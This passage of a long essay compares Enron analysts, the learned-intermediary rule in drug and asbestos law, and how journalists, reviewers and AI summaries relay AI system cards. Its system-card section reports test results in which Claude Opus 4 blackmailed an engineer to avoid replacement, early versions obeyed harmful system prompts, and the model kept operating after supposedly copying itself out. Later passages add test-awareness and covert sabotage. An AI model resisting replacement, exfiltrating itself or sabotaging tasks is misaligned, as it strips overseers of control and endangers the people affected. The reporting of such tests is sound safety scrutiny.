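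Conflicts of interest are one explanation. Enron sold securities about 30 times in 2000 and 2001, and banks competed for the fees. An analyst's bonus, which could be more than three-quarters of his pay, depended partly on his bank's profits. In 1998 Enron threatened to withhold business from Merrill Lynch because of a poor rating, according to a memo from Merrill's bankers. The analyst soon left, and his replacement immediately raised the rating to "buy". Companies could also refuse to take a critical analyst's calls, much as an AI company could cut off an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

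Analysts without banking ties judged Enron more harshly from the same filings, as expected if conflicts explain the ratings. *Forbes* found that six of eight independent investment newsletters had recommended selling before November 2001, three of them as early as March or April. Conflicts should also sometimes lead analysts to recommend shares they don't believe in. New York's attorney general found emails in which Merrill's internet analysts called one company a "piece of junk" while officially recommending its shares. No such emails about Enron came out at the hearing, and the four Enron analysts denied that their banks' interests had influenced them.

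Steven Schwarcz, another law professor, blamed complexity in a 2004 article, *Rethinking the Disclosure Paradigm in a World of Complexity*. He argued that some financial structures are too complicated for most investors, including institutions with expert staff, to understand from any disclosure, because a short summary leaves out what matters and most readers can't follow a full account. If he is right, independent experts would do little better than those with conflicts of interest, and longer filings would not help. Schwarcz therefore wanted the law to restrict managers' conflicts of interest in such deals, in addition to requiring disclosure.

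Enron's complexity doesn't explain why anyone would recommend its shares. Congressional investigators counted 3,500 Enron entities, 441 of them in the Cayman Islands, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*. Even analysts at the rating agencies Standard & Poor's and Fitch told McLean that they could not make sense of the numbers. But an analyst who can't tell how a company makes its money has learned something important about it, and can tell clients so. *Looking for Answers in the Enron Story* (Nieman Reports, 2002) observed that "I don't get it" was a hard admission for people whose job was to understand Enron. Chanos and Off Wall Street saw enough to stay away from the company without untangling its whole structure.

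In *Blinded by the Light*, Paredes (2003) worried more about the amount of information than its difficulty. People have limited attention, so they take shortcuts when they face too much material, and past a certain point they make worse decisions than they would with less. Paredes asked whether this also happens to the expert "filters" on whom securities law relies, and called for more research before regulators cut back disclosure. If overload was the problem, analysts missed warnings they could have understood, and we would expect them to have changed their minds once someone pointed the warnings out.

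Overload could explain why an analyst would fail to connect note 16 with page 29 of the proxy statement, or would rely on Enron's rising revenue without checking where it came from. Howard Schilit, who ran a research firm, told the Senate that he had filled three pages with warning signs after an hour with the accounts, though he already knew that Enron had collapsed. Overload is a weaker explanation for Launer, who had heard Off Wall Street's main points and dismissed them.

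Of the three explanations, conflicts of interest best account for the difference between the banks' analysts and the independent ones. They explain the credit rating agencies' failure less well. The Senate staff thought the agencies were free of the analysts' kind of conflict and blamed them for not asking enough questions. Rating agencies failed in a similar way before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave their highest ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. The issuers of those securities paid for the ratings, so an agency that was too strict could lose business to its rivals.

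Some researchers doubt that the conflicts did much harm. In *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, Agrawal and Chen (2008) studied how prices and trading responded when analysts changed their ratings. They concluded that the market recognised the conflicts and discounted the advice. James Spindler, in a 2005 article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that analysts could hardly have fooled anyone, because research reports had to disclose banking ties and the press had discussed them for years. This is a reasonable account of professional traders, but it fits badly with the experience of three women in Florida who had formed an investment club and lost thousands of dollars on technology shares. One of them said they had trusted the analysts at the big firms because the analysts were the ones visiting the companies.

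### Separating research from banking

Congress addressed analysts' conflicts of interest in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the securities industry's own regulators wrote new rules. In April 2003, ten investment firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003). The settlement required them to put bankers and analysts in physically separate departments, stop basing analysts' pay on banking revenue, and keep analysts out of sales pitches for banking work. They also had to publish their analysts' past ratings and give customers research from at least three independent firms for five years, with about $432.5 million of the money going to that research.

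Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) found in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* that optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative after the reforms. Many firms had also switched from five possible ratings to three, so a simple before-and-after count of "buys" is harder to interpret. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reviewed studies like this in 2012 and found that they generally linked the reforms to better recommendations.

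Ordinary investors may have gained less than professionals from cleaner research. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* describes a study of 3,563 "top picks" from 1999 to 2016, the shares analysts recommended most strongly. Institutions were less likely to buy the bad picks, but retail investors did not tell good from bad. Sinan Gokkaya, one of the researchers, explained that institutions pay for research and can question the analysts directly, while retail investors get only the published report.

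In December 2025 the SEC agreed to end the settlement's remaining restrictions, as it explained in *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), and a court approved the change. In *Time to Move On*, Cook defended the decision as head of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. FINRA's rules keep bankers away from analysts' pay and draft reports, and they cover more than 250 firms that the settlement never reached. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected to losing the requirement that a chaperone be present whenever bankers and analysts communicate. Cook replied that analysts at several firms under the settlement had still improperly pursued banking business in 2014.

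### Who benefited from the early warnings

Chanos's investors profited from his analysis, and Off Wall Street's clients could sell at nearly $60. Neither Chanos nor Off Wall Street had any duty to warn the public. Weil's article appeared only in a regional edition. McLean's appeared in a national magazine, but five months later thirteen of the fifteen analysts were still telling people to buy.

The share price reflected some of the sceptics' doubts, so even buyers who had never heard of the sceptics paid less. Someone who bought at the end of September 2001 paid about $25 a share, compared with $84 in January. By November 29 the shares were worth 36 cents. That buyer had avoided most of the earlier fall but still lost almost everything, because the September price did not yet reflect how much trouble Enron was in.

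Employees who already owned the shares needed a warning while the price was high. A worker who learned of Chanos's reasons in November 2000 could have sold for more than $70 a share, but the buyer would then have taken the loss. If everyone had believed the warning at once, existing owners would still have lost money, but the lower price would have protected people who bought over the next year, and Enron would have found it harder to keep raising money. For the warning to have that effect, the few experts who understood the filings also had to tell the people at risk, who had to believe them over the analysts at the country's largest banks.

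## Drug warnings given to the doctor instead of the patient

American courts allow a drug company to warn the doctor instead of the patient, relying on the prescribing doctor's duty to tell the patient about the drug's risks. This is the established legal rule closest to the claim that an AI company can satisfy its duty to the public by informing experts. Unlike prescribing doctors, the short sellers and researchers who saw through Enron had no duty to warn the company's employees.

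### The learned intermediary rule

Manufacturers generally have to warn users of dangers that users would not otherwise know about. Courts make an exception for prescription drugs, called the learned intermediary rule. If the company adequately warns the prescribing doctor, it has met its duty to the patient, even if the doctor never mentions the danger. Rybicki and Sacks (2025), writing for defence lawyers, report that state and federal courts across the country have adopted this rule.

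The Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia, in *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl* (2007), traced the rule that a drug manufacturer may warn the doctor instead of the patient to a 1948 New York case. A thirteen-month-old child died after receiving too large a dose of a prescription drug, and the New York court dismissed the claim against the manufacturer. It saw no reason to expect that a doctor who relied on the manufacturer's information would prescribe the drug without knowing that information.

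The term "learned intermediary" comes from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966). Maxine Cornish was among the small share of patients in whom one of Sterling's drugs caused a side effect that led to blindness, and she argued that Sterling should have told doctors to watch for it. A federal appeals court upheld the jury's verdict in her favour. It called the doctor "a learned intermediary between the purchaser and the manufacturer" and thought a properly warned doctor had an excellent chance of preventing the injury, particularly since the damage came on slowly. Drug companies now use the phrase in their defence, but the court used it to explain why Sterling should have given a warning.

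Courts have given several reasons for the rule. The doctor chooses the drug, and the patient relies on the doctor's judgement. The doctor also knows things about the patient that the company cannot, such as a heart condition that would make the drug dangerous. Companies used to have no good way to reach patients, and judges worried that direct warnings would come between patients and their doctors. In 1971 a California court repeated a commentator's fear that a patient who received all the technical detail "might actually object to the use of the drug" and so put his life at risk. Judges who expect patients to give informed consent would find that last reason hard to accept today.

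A standard version of the rule appears in section 6(d) of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of the Law of Torts* (1998), a summary of US law that courts often follow. The manufacturer must give reasonable warnings to doctors and other medical staff who can reduce the risk of harm by following them. It must warn the patient directly when it knows, or has reason to know, that the staff will not be able to do so. The doctor must therefore be able to act on the warning as well as understand the drug, for instance by choosing another drug, lowering the dose or testing for early signs of damage.

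### When a warning to the doctor is not enough

In March 1963 Glynn Davis, a healthy 39-year-old, took Wyeth's oral polio vaccine at a public clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. Within thirty days he had symptoms of polio, and he remained paralysed from the waist down. Six months earlier the US Surgeon General had reported that this type of vaccine appeared to cause polio in fewer than one case per million doses, mostly in adults. Wyeth's salesman told the medical society running the campaign about this, and the company put a leaflet in each 100-dose bottle. The town had no doctor, so a pharmacist, who had not read the leaflet, gave out the vaccine. Posters urging people to "KO Polio" did not mention any risk.

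In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.* (1968), the Ninth Circuit ruled that Wyeth had not met its duty to warn. Because no doctor had weighed the risk for each patient, Wyeth had to make sure that warnings reached the people taking the vaccine, either by warning them itself or by obliging the medical society to do so. Wyeth argued that a risk below one in a million was too small to mention. The judges compared it with the chance that an American over 20 would catch polio naturally, about 0.9 in a million that year, and concluded that an adult might reasonably have accepted or refused the vaccine. Neither Wyeth nor the medical society could make that choice "for all comers". The dissenting judge thought Wyeth had done enough by informing the society, which ran the programme.

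Wyeth's salesman had helped to organise the clinics in that case, but in *Reyes v. Wyeth* (1974) the company had only shipped vaccine to the Texas health department, with a leaflet describing the risk. A young girl developed polio after a visit to a county clinic. Another federal appeals court held Wyeth liable because the company knew that patients at such clinics got no individual medical advice.

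The National Research Council (1985), in *Vaccine Supply and Innovation*, sharply criticised this decision. It could not see how Wyeth could warn patients at distant clinics it had nothing to do with, or why the company could not trust a state health department to do its job. Polio was already spreading in the area, so the girl's mother would very probably have accepted the vaccine even if warned. The court had suggested that she could have asked for a different vaccine first, but no American company made that vaccine between 1968 and 1975. These are good objections to making Wyeth pay, but weaker objections to telling the mother, since the court also cared about her right to choose which risks to take.

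In 1973, when Carole MacDonald was 26, her gynaecologist prescribed Ortho's contraceptive pills. About three years later, she had a stroke that destroyed roughly a fifth of her brain tissue. The pill dispenser carried a warning about potentially fatal blood clots, and a booklet mentioned clots in the brain, but neither used the word "stroke". MacDonald testified that she would not have taken the pills if she had known they could cause a stroke. The jury found that Ortho had adequately warned the gynaecologist but not MacDonald.

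In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1985), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts decided for MacDonald, although Ortho would have won under the usual rule. The judges reasoned that a healthy woman choosing a contraceptive makes much of the decision herself and may see her doctor about it only once a year. Ortho could also reach her in writing, as federal regulations already required. The dissenting judge replied that a doctor still had to approve the prescription and explain the important risks, and that nearly every other court had applied the usual rule to the pill.

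Norplant was a contraceptive that doctors implanted under the skin. Wyeth had given doctors full warnings, but its advertisements on television and in women's magazines left out some of the side effects. In *Saray Perez, et al. v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc., et al* (1999), the Supreme Court of New Jersey decided that a company that advertises a drug to patients cannot automatically rely on its warnings to doctors. The vote was five to two, according to California Healthline's *SIDE EFFECTS*. Because drug companies had spent $1.3 billion on advertising in 1998, the judges did not believe that the companies lacked a way to reach patients. They also cited a 1997 survey in which only a third of patients had heard from their doctors about dangerous side effects of their drugs. The decision is awkward for any AI company that advertises the benefits of its models to the public but describes the risks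 only in a document for experts.

### West Virginia rejects the rule and then adopts it

In May 1999 Nancy Gellner's doctor prescribed Propulsid, a drug made by a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary. She died suddenly three days after she started taking it. The company argued that it had needed to warn only the doctor, but in *Karl* three of the five justices on West Virginia's Supreme Court of Appeals disagreed. They saw no benefit in adopting the company's rule when it needed so many exceptions, and they thought that companies able to warn patients in the exceptional cases could also warn them in the others. They also found that the rule was less widely adopted than its supporters claimed. One federal court had counted 48 states that applied or recognised it, but the justices counted only 22 in which the legislature or the highest court had adopted it.

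Their most general argument was that drug companies profit from sales and know the dangers, while patients bear the risk to their health. This is close to the argument that the factory owner must tell the town about the explosive chemical.

A separate opinion in *State Ex Rel. Johnson & Johnson Corp. v. Karl* added that the rule discourages clear writing. If only a "learned" reader has to understand a warning, it can "drone on for pages" until only a highly trained doctor with plenty of free time could understand it. A similar criticism could apply to a 186-page Risk Report, although a four-page summary helps.

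The West Virginia Legislature's *SB 15* (2016) reversed the decision. Under *West Virginia Code §55-7-30*, the section it created, a patient who sues over an inadequate warning must prove that the company unreasonably failed to warn health-care providers who could have reduced the risk. Legislators omitted the Restatement's provision for warning patients directly when doctors cannot reduce the risk, but left judges room to develop the rule. They described the section as "limiting civil liability", which a state may want to do for reasons unrelated to what a company owes patients.

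California has kept the rule but gives more weight to the patient's own decision. According to Mealey's *California High Court Answers Question On Role Of Stronger Warning In Causation* (2024), the state's supreme court held that patients can prove a stronger warning would have prevented their injury by showing that a prudent person who heard it from the doctor would have refused the treatment, even if the doctor still recommended it. Faegre Drinker's *California Supreme Court Walks Middle Ground on Warnings Causation* stressed that the company's duty is still to warn the doctor. But the ruling makes sense only if doctors are supposed to pass warnings on.

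### Suppliers who rely on their customers

Companies that sell industrial materials often cannot warn everyone who will come into contact with them. Under section 388, comment n, of an earlier Restatement, from 1965, a supplier that warns only its direct customer has done enough if it can be reasonably confident that the information "will reach those whose safety depends on their having it". How confident it has to be depends on how bad the harm could be, how likely that harm is and how much trouble direct warnings would cause.

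William Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver, handled Johns-Manville's cement pipes between 1969 and 1979. The pipes gave off dust and contained traces of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, which Special Electric had helped supply. Nobody warned Webb, and in 2011 he learned that he had mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Special Electric argued that it did not need to warn Johns-Manville, the oldest and largest American manufacturer of asbestos products, about the danger.

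In *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), the Supreme Court of California restored the jury's verdict for Webb and set a two-part test. The supplier must warn its customer unless it knows that the customer is already aware, or should be aware, of the specific danger. The supplier must also have actually and reasonably relied on the customer to warn the people who would later encounter the material. The supplier must prove both parts.

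Special Electric had not done so. Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos, but there was no evidence that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was, and at least one Special Electric salesperson had told customers that crocidolite was safer. There was also no sign that Special Electric had counted on Johns-Manville to warn people like Webb. A former Johns-Manville employee testified that the company had not even warned its own workers before the mid-1970s.

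The judges contrasted this with an earlier case about ski bindings that did not release properly from certain boots. The manufacturer had told a rental shop about the problem and how to treat the boots, but had not told individual skiers. Warning the shop was enough, because the manufacturer had no effective way to warn skiers and the shop had its own legal duty to them. The judges in *Webb* added that even when an intermediary has such a duty, a supplier cannot ignore evidence that the warning may not reach users. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye, who disagreed with part of the ruling, thought that advances in information technology might now let suppliers warn many users directly.

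### Could a journalist, an academic or an evaluator take the doctor's place?

These cases suggest five conditions for giving a warning through someone else.

1. The company knows who the intermediary is.
2. The intermediary has a duty of its own to the people at risk.
3. The company gives the intermediary an adequate warning.
4. The company actually relies on the intermediary to use the warning or pass it on, and has good reason to.
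5. The intermediary controls a decision that can prevent the harm.

Courts do not always require all five conditions. The judges in *Webb* treated the intermediary's own duty as important but not essential, and control over a decision matters most in the drug cases. A doctor who sees the patient and writes the prescription normally meets all five.

A company usually doesn't know which academics will download its system card, and it knows only some of the journalists who will write about it. It does know an evaluator (an outside organisation that tests its models or examines its safety claims) if it has hired the evaluator or given it access. A company can hardly judge whether people are careful and willing to speak up if it doesn't know who they are.

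Journalists should report accurately, but they don't have to cover every danger, and an editor can always choose another subject. Academics have duties to their students and to the people they study, but none of these obliges them to read a new system card. An evaluator may have promised to do certain work, but perhaps only to the company, and a confidentiality agreement could even prevent it from warning anyone. The decision in *Davis* suggests a remedy, since Wyeth could have made the medical society agree to warn patients. An AI company could likewise sign an agreement that requires the evaluator to tell the public, in plain words, about any serious danger it finds. The company would then discharge its duty by handing it over, as the lifeguard does.

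All three can read what the company publishes, and an evaluator may see more. But even experts who understand the technical language can't pass on what the company has left out, such as the contractor platforms missing from Anthropic's February Risk Report. They may also fail to pass on a risk that is described vaguely. In another polio case that the National Research Council described, a paediatrician had seen the manufacturer's leaflet but thought it put the risk in "a very nebulous way", so he did not warn the child's mother, who caught the disease. The judges in *MacDonald* quoted an Ohio court's view that a warning can also be inadequate because it comes too late, sounds reluctant or lacks urgency. By that standard, disclosing a danger deep inside a long report may not adequately warn even an expert.

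A company has actually relied on a journalist to explain a risk only if it expected the journalist's article when it decided how to publish the risk. If it publishes a system card, makes no arrangements with anyone, and later discovers that a journalist has explained the main risk very well, the public has benefited, but the company was lucky. For its reliance to be reasonable, the company also needs some evidence that the article will appear, which it could get by checking what reporters picked up from its earlier system cards. If they repeatedly missed serious findings, the company would have a reason to announce the next one itself. The Supreme Court of California expects more of a supplier when the material is extremely dangerous, and AI companies describe some of the risks of their models as catastrophic.

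Journalists, academics and evaluators all have much less control than a doctor. A patient cannot legally get a prescription drug unless a doctor agrees, but a company can release a model regardless of what journalists or academics write about it. Evaluators can recommend a delay or another safeguard, but the company usually decides whether to follow the recommendation. All three can influence the people who have control, including legislators and the company's managers. Because they can protect people only by persuading others, it matters more than it does for a doctor that their message reaches them.

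Among evaluators, journalists and academics, evaluators could come closest to the doctor's position, provided they had agreed to warn the public and were free to do so. Journalists and academics can be extremely useful without meeting these conditions, as newspapers can be to patients. But no court would excuse a drug company from warning doctors just because a health reporter might read its leaflet.

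### Liability and moral duty

An AI company could fairly object that courts developed these rules to decide who pays when a product injures someone, mostly with products that people choose to use. A moral duty to the public might be less demanding. MacDonald could have refused the pill, but a person warned that a stranger might use an AI model to start an epidemic would often have little to decide, because no individual can opt out of that risk. It would also be absurd to require a company to ensure that everyone on Earth understands its system card. The criticism of *Reyes* seems right here, because it is unfair to blame a company for every failure in a chain of communication it does not control.

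In other ways the law may require too little. Judges and legislators have to worry that large damages will drive useful products off the market, and the National Research Council wrote when many people feared this would happen to vaccines. A company that does only what the law requires has not necessarily treated people well. Courts also usually consider a warning only after an injury, and ask whether it would have prevented the injury. If a company hides a serious danger for ten years and nothing goes wrong, it may owe nobody any money, but it has still kept people from objecting to a risk to their lives. Patients at least hope to benefit from the drug they take, whereas some of the people an AI model endangers may get nothing from it.

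The point about choice also applies less well to asbestos than to drugs. Webb handled the pipes because it was his job, and he had never been a customer of Special Electric. The Chief Justice noted that workers carried crocidolite home on their clothes, where it endangered relatives who hugged them or did the laundry. Those relatives had not chosen the exposure and had no doctor or employer to pass on a warning. People who live with the risks of AI without using it are in a similar position, and they have the greatest need for someone who has agreed to warn them.

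It therefore seems reasonable not to require the company to warn every person individually, as long as it has good grounds for expecting someone to pass the warning on or act on it. The company can partly create those grounds by asking named experts to do this and then checking whether they have.

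## How the press and independent writers pass on system cards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card of about 120 pages. In one of the tests it described, the model blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. Newspapers, business magazines and a computer games site reported the result.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic told the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer called off the replacement. Even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values, the model used blackmail in 84 percent of runs. The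 rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

The card includes several caveats. Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. It made almost no attempt to hide its actions, and Anthropic saw no sign of such behaviour in ordinary use. The company called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model, though more common than in earlier ones.

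The 84 percent figure applies only after someone has put the model in this situation, so blackmail could still be rare in actual use. If one conversation in a million closely resembled the test, the model would attempt blackmail in fewer than one conversation in a million. Nobody knows the real proportion, so the test can't show how likely the model is to blackmail anyone. It does show that the model would sometimes attempt blackmail, which matters because companies allow this software to read their email.

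### Which caveats survived

The table compares three early reports: the BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, *Fortune*'s *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025), and Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025).

| In the system card | BBC | Nolan | Axios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in 84% of runs | "often" | "most" | "on multiple occasions" |
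| Only two options, by design | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model prefers ethical means | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Extreme actions rare and hard to elicit | Yes | No | No |
| Early versions obeyed dangerous instructions | No | Yes | No |
| Outside testers advised against releasing an early version | No | Yes | Yes |
| Final model usually continued an escape already under way | No | No | No |

The BBC described the blackmail test most carefully, but Nolan covered more of the card. Axios did not mention that the testers had closed off the model's other options, though its reporters questioned Anthropic's executives at a conference that day. They also reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in a separate session that once models could threaten humanity, testing would not be enough to show they were safe.

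Some headlines were much worse. In *Entrepreneur*, the headline of Shibu's *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (2025) warned that this would happen "If You Try to Shut It Down". Nothing in the card supports that prediction for an ordinary user. The line under the headline mentioned the choice between blackmail and deactivation, but people who scroll past a story may read only the headline. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* put the 84 percent figure in its headline without any conditions. Some coverage kept the main caveat. A month later, Fortune (2025) still called the test "highly engineered" and explained that it left the model two options.

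### What the reports left out

Anthropic considered the model's willingness to follow harmful system prompts the most worrying result, ahead of blackmail. System prompts are the instructions a developer gives a model before a user starts talking to it. In simulations, early versions told to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web bought fentanyl and stolen identities, and tried hard to find weapons-grade nuclear material. Early versions also gave advice on terrorist attacks against infrastructure.

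While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained the model without the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset, made several other changes and concluded that it had largely fixed the problem before release. Of the three reports, only Nolan's mentions any of this.

An editor could defend leading with blackmail, because the released model still did it, while the public never used the versions that tried to buy uranium. But none of the three reports mentioned something else the released model did. If it believed it had already copied itself from Anthropic's servers without permission, it usually kept trying to operate independently. Anthropic had added training against this only very late, and the behaviour was "still largely present in the final model". The company was not alarmed, because it trusted its security and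 the model generally avoided starting attempts to copy itself. That judgement may well be right, but the three reports gave their readers no chance to consider it.

Nolan and Axios both reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that Anthropic had hired, advised against releasing an early version of the model. Neither added that Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final version. Anthropic inferred from other tests that the final version behaved about as well as models already on the market. Readers needed this information, which was on page 31 of the system card, to judge whether Anthropic had dealt with Apollo's objection.

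### What later tests found

Anthropic later expanded the blackmail test so that models could also attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Its October 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld the full results, and the blogger Willison (2025) quoted the card's explanation. The model's responses often included remarks that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in a real emergency.

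In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed anyone in the test, compared with up to 96 percent of runs for Opus 4. The company added that its methods could not yet rule out a model choosing to do something catastrophic on its own. The German technology site heise, in *Anthropic finds answer*, described the problem as "now considered solved". That is reasonable if "the problem" means the test, though a perfect score is weaker evidence when models can recognise that they are being tested. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched several companies' models for other failures in similar simulations and found some, including covert sabotage and help with fraud.

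### How long a card takes to read

The system card for Claude 3.5, from June 2024, had six pages of assessment, according to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026). Willison noted that the Opus 4 card, from May 2025, was nearly three times as long as the card before it. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had 244 pages, according to *Overview*, an online guide to the card. The card for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, had 319 pages.

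The text of Anthropic's 319-page Fable 5 card comes to roughly 90,000 words, which would take a little over six hours to read at 240 words a minute. A reporter with a deadline that afternoon cannot read it all, and someone who did would still need time to work out which results mattered.

A system card can also change after people have read it. Anthropic published the Fable 5 card on June 9, 2026 and revised it on June 11 and June 25. Until the June 25 revision, the executive summary listed the model's alignment risk as "low" while the full assessment in Section 2.4 gave it as "very low", so anyone who read only the summary got the wrong rating.

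A short card would not necessarily help. Opus 4's card was long partly because it was Anthropic's first to include a detailed assessment of the model's alignment. Journalists also cannot report on a card until it is published, and when Opus 4's came out, Google and OpenAI were facing criticism because cards for their latest models were late or missing, as Nolan reported.

### The people who read whole cards

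Very few people regularly work through system cards and publish what they find. The best known is probably Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and Mowshowitz published a review of the system card two days later. In one heading, he accuses Anthropic of "gaslighting" readers about one of the possible dangers of greater autonomy.

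These reviews evaluate the cards as well as summarize them. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for instance, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had run its agent safety tests only on Mythos 5, the version without the extra safeguards, although most customers would use Fable 5. He also thought the model had probably crossed the danger threshold for new biological weapons, judging by the threshold's purpose rather than its technical definition. Anthropic considered it a close call and decided that the model had not. He gave the alignment rating as "very low", which matches Section 2.4 rather than the mistaken summary.

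In *Claude Opus 4.6*, written earlier in 2026, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but argued that the process behind it was "breaking down". Such a breakdown is hard to notice from the outcomes alone, and it takes a reader who has followed the process through several system cards to see it.

Mowshowitz increasingly focuses on what has changed since the last card. This is sensible, and most investors in *Lazy Prices* failed to do it with annual reports. But a serious problem that stays the same from one card to the next can drop out of the reviews. He also admits to skipping parts of the 319 pages.

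The reviews are not really for the general public either. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, from September 2026, is about 4,500 words long, or 23 minutes' reading, and leaves the model's abilities and welfare to other posts. It is meant to be "broadly readable" but assumes some knowledge of system cards. That makes it useful to a journalist or a legislator's adviser, who could explain the important points to everyone else. So there may be two intermediaries between the card and the public, and either can leave out a caveat.

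### The safeguard that people did notice

Readers sometimes quickly spot a practice described in a system card and force the company to change it. The original Fable 5 card disclosed that when users asked for help building competing advanced models, Anthropic would in some cases make the model less useful without telling them. For other restricted subjects, such as hacking, users could see that a weaker model had taken over. Anthropic described the hidden measure in Section 1.5 but not in the executive summary.

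Within an hour of someone posting the card on the forum Hacker News, another user quoted Anthropic's statement that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". An outcry followed, and within 48 hours Anthropic reversed the policy so that users would always see when the weaker model took over. Mowshowitz, whose review came out after the reversal, called the original policy a serious mistake and complained that the company had buried the disclosure in the card. He thought he understood the motive, since a visible switch shows people which requests trigger the filter and helps them get around it.

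This is the best example so far of publication helping to protect people. Readers with no formal role found an objectionable policy in a technical document and got it changed in two days. But many of them built software with AI and could imagine the hidden measure affecting their own work. The missing bioweapon filters described in Anthropic's August Risk Report created a small risk for everyone but did not inconvenience any particular reader, which may be partly why they attracted so little attention. If so, the people who read these documents will probably protect users better than they protect people who don't use the product.

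### AI models as intermediaries

*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* advises confused readers to ask an AI model. This is good advice for many people, because a model can quickly go through 319 pages, explain a term and answer follow-up questions. No newspaper can do that for each reader. Mowshowitz used Claude while reviewing the Fable 5 card, but Fable's filters stopped it from discussing the card, so he had to ask Opus 4.8 instead.

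The main danger is overgeneralisation, which the headlines illustrate. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined whether chatbots make scientific findings sound broader than they are. If a trial finds that a drug helped men over 60, a summary that claims the drug "helps patients" has overgeneralised. The claim "Claude Opus 4 blackmails engineers" overgeneralises from the blackmail test in the same way.

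Researchers gave scientific abstracts and articles to ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Llama, and analysed 4,900 summaries. The worst model drew overly broad conclusions in 73 percent of cases, according to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*. Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings* adds that some chatbots were nearly five times as likely as human summarisers to overgeneralise. Chatbots asked to be accurate were about twice as likely to overgeneralise as those asked for a simple summary, according to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*.

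The study appeared in spring 2025, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable than any it covered, so the percentages may no longer hold. But I would not assume the problem has gone away, because Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

 

Anyone can check a current model in the same way as the three news reports, by listing the caveats in a system card, asking the model for a summary, and counting how many caveats remain. A company could easily do this before publishing a system card and rewrite the passages that summaries tend to distort.

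An AI summary also may not be independent when the model comes from the company that wrote the card. In a related test, Anthropic gave Opus 4 sets of opinion pieces for and against AI and asked it to summarise them for a daily news bulletin. The model mentioned both kinds equally often. This is mildly reassuring, but the test was small, Anthropic ran it itself, and the articles were not about the model's own faults.

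### Relying on people who owe nothing

Journalists and bloggers have advantages over other intermediaries: they are fast, they can publish criticism without the company's permission, and large outlets reach people who would never look for a system card. Through their coverage, many people learned in 2025 that an AI model had attempted blackmail in a test, and many of them also learned that the test was contrived.

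It is harder to show that the coverage protected anyone. Anthropic later improved its safety training, but it says it did so because of its own test results. The press also chose the story for its drama, as it usually does. An affair and a threat are more dramatic than a missing dataset, even if the dataset mattered more to whether the model would help a terrorist. A company that knows this can't reasonably expect reporters to find the most important result themselves, but it can put that result at the top of the card in plain words. The abstract of the Opus 4 card listed the kinds of tests Anthropic had run but none of the worrying results, so the executive summary in the Fable 5 card was a clear improvement.

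Mowshowitz has made no commitment to keep reviewing system cards and could stop at any time. Other people would still read parts of the cards, and AI models would make it easier for a successor to catch up, but for a while there might be nobody who remembered what the last five cards had claimed. Anthropic could pay someone to do the job, but readers would then have less reason to trust the reviews. A foundation or a group of newspapers could pay instead, and require the reviewer to cover every card and report the most serious finding in words anyone could follow.

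## Academic indexes and watchdog groups that score AI companies

A few academic teams and non-profit groups review AI companies' documents using a fixed method and give each company a grade. Like the analysts' ratings of Enron, a grade such as "C+" can be understood quickly by someone who will never open a system card. Most people see the grade without the reasoning, as with a "buy" rating.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

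*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main AI model. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point: 34 concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 concern what happens after release. On one indicator, no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests it uses to measure the model's abilities. This overlap matters because a model trained on the test answers will look more capable than it is.

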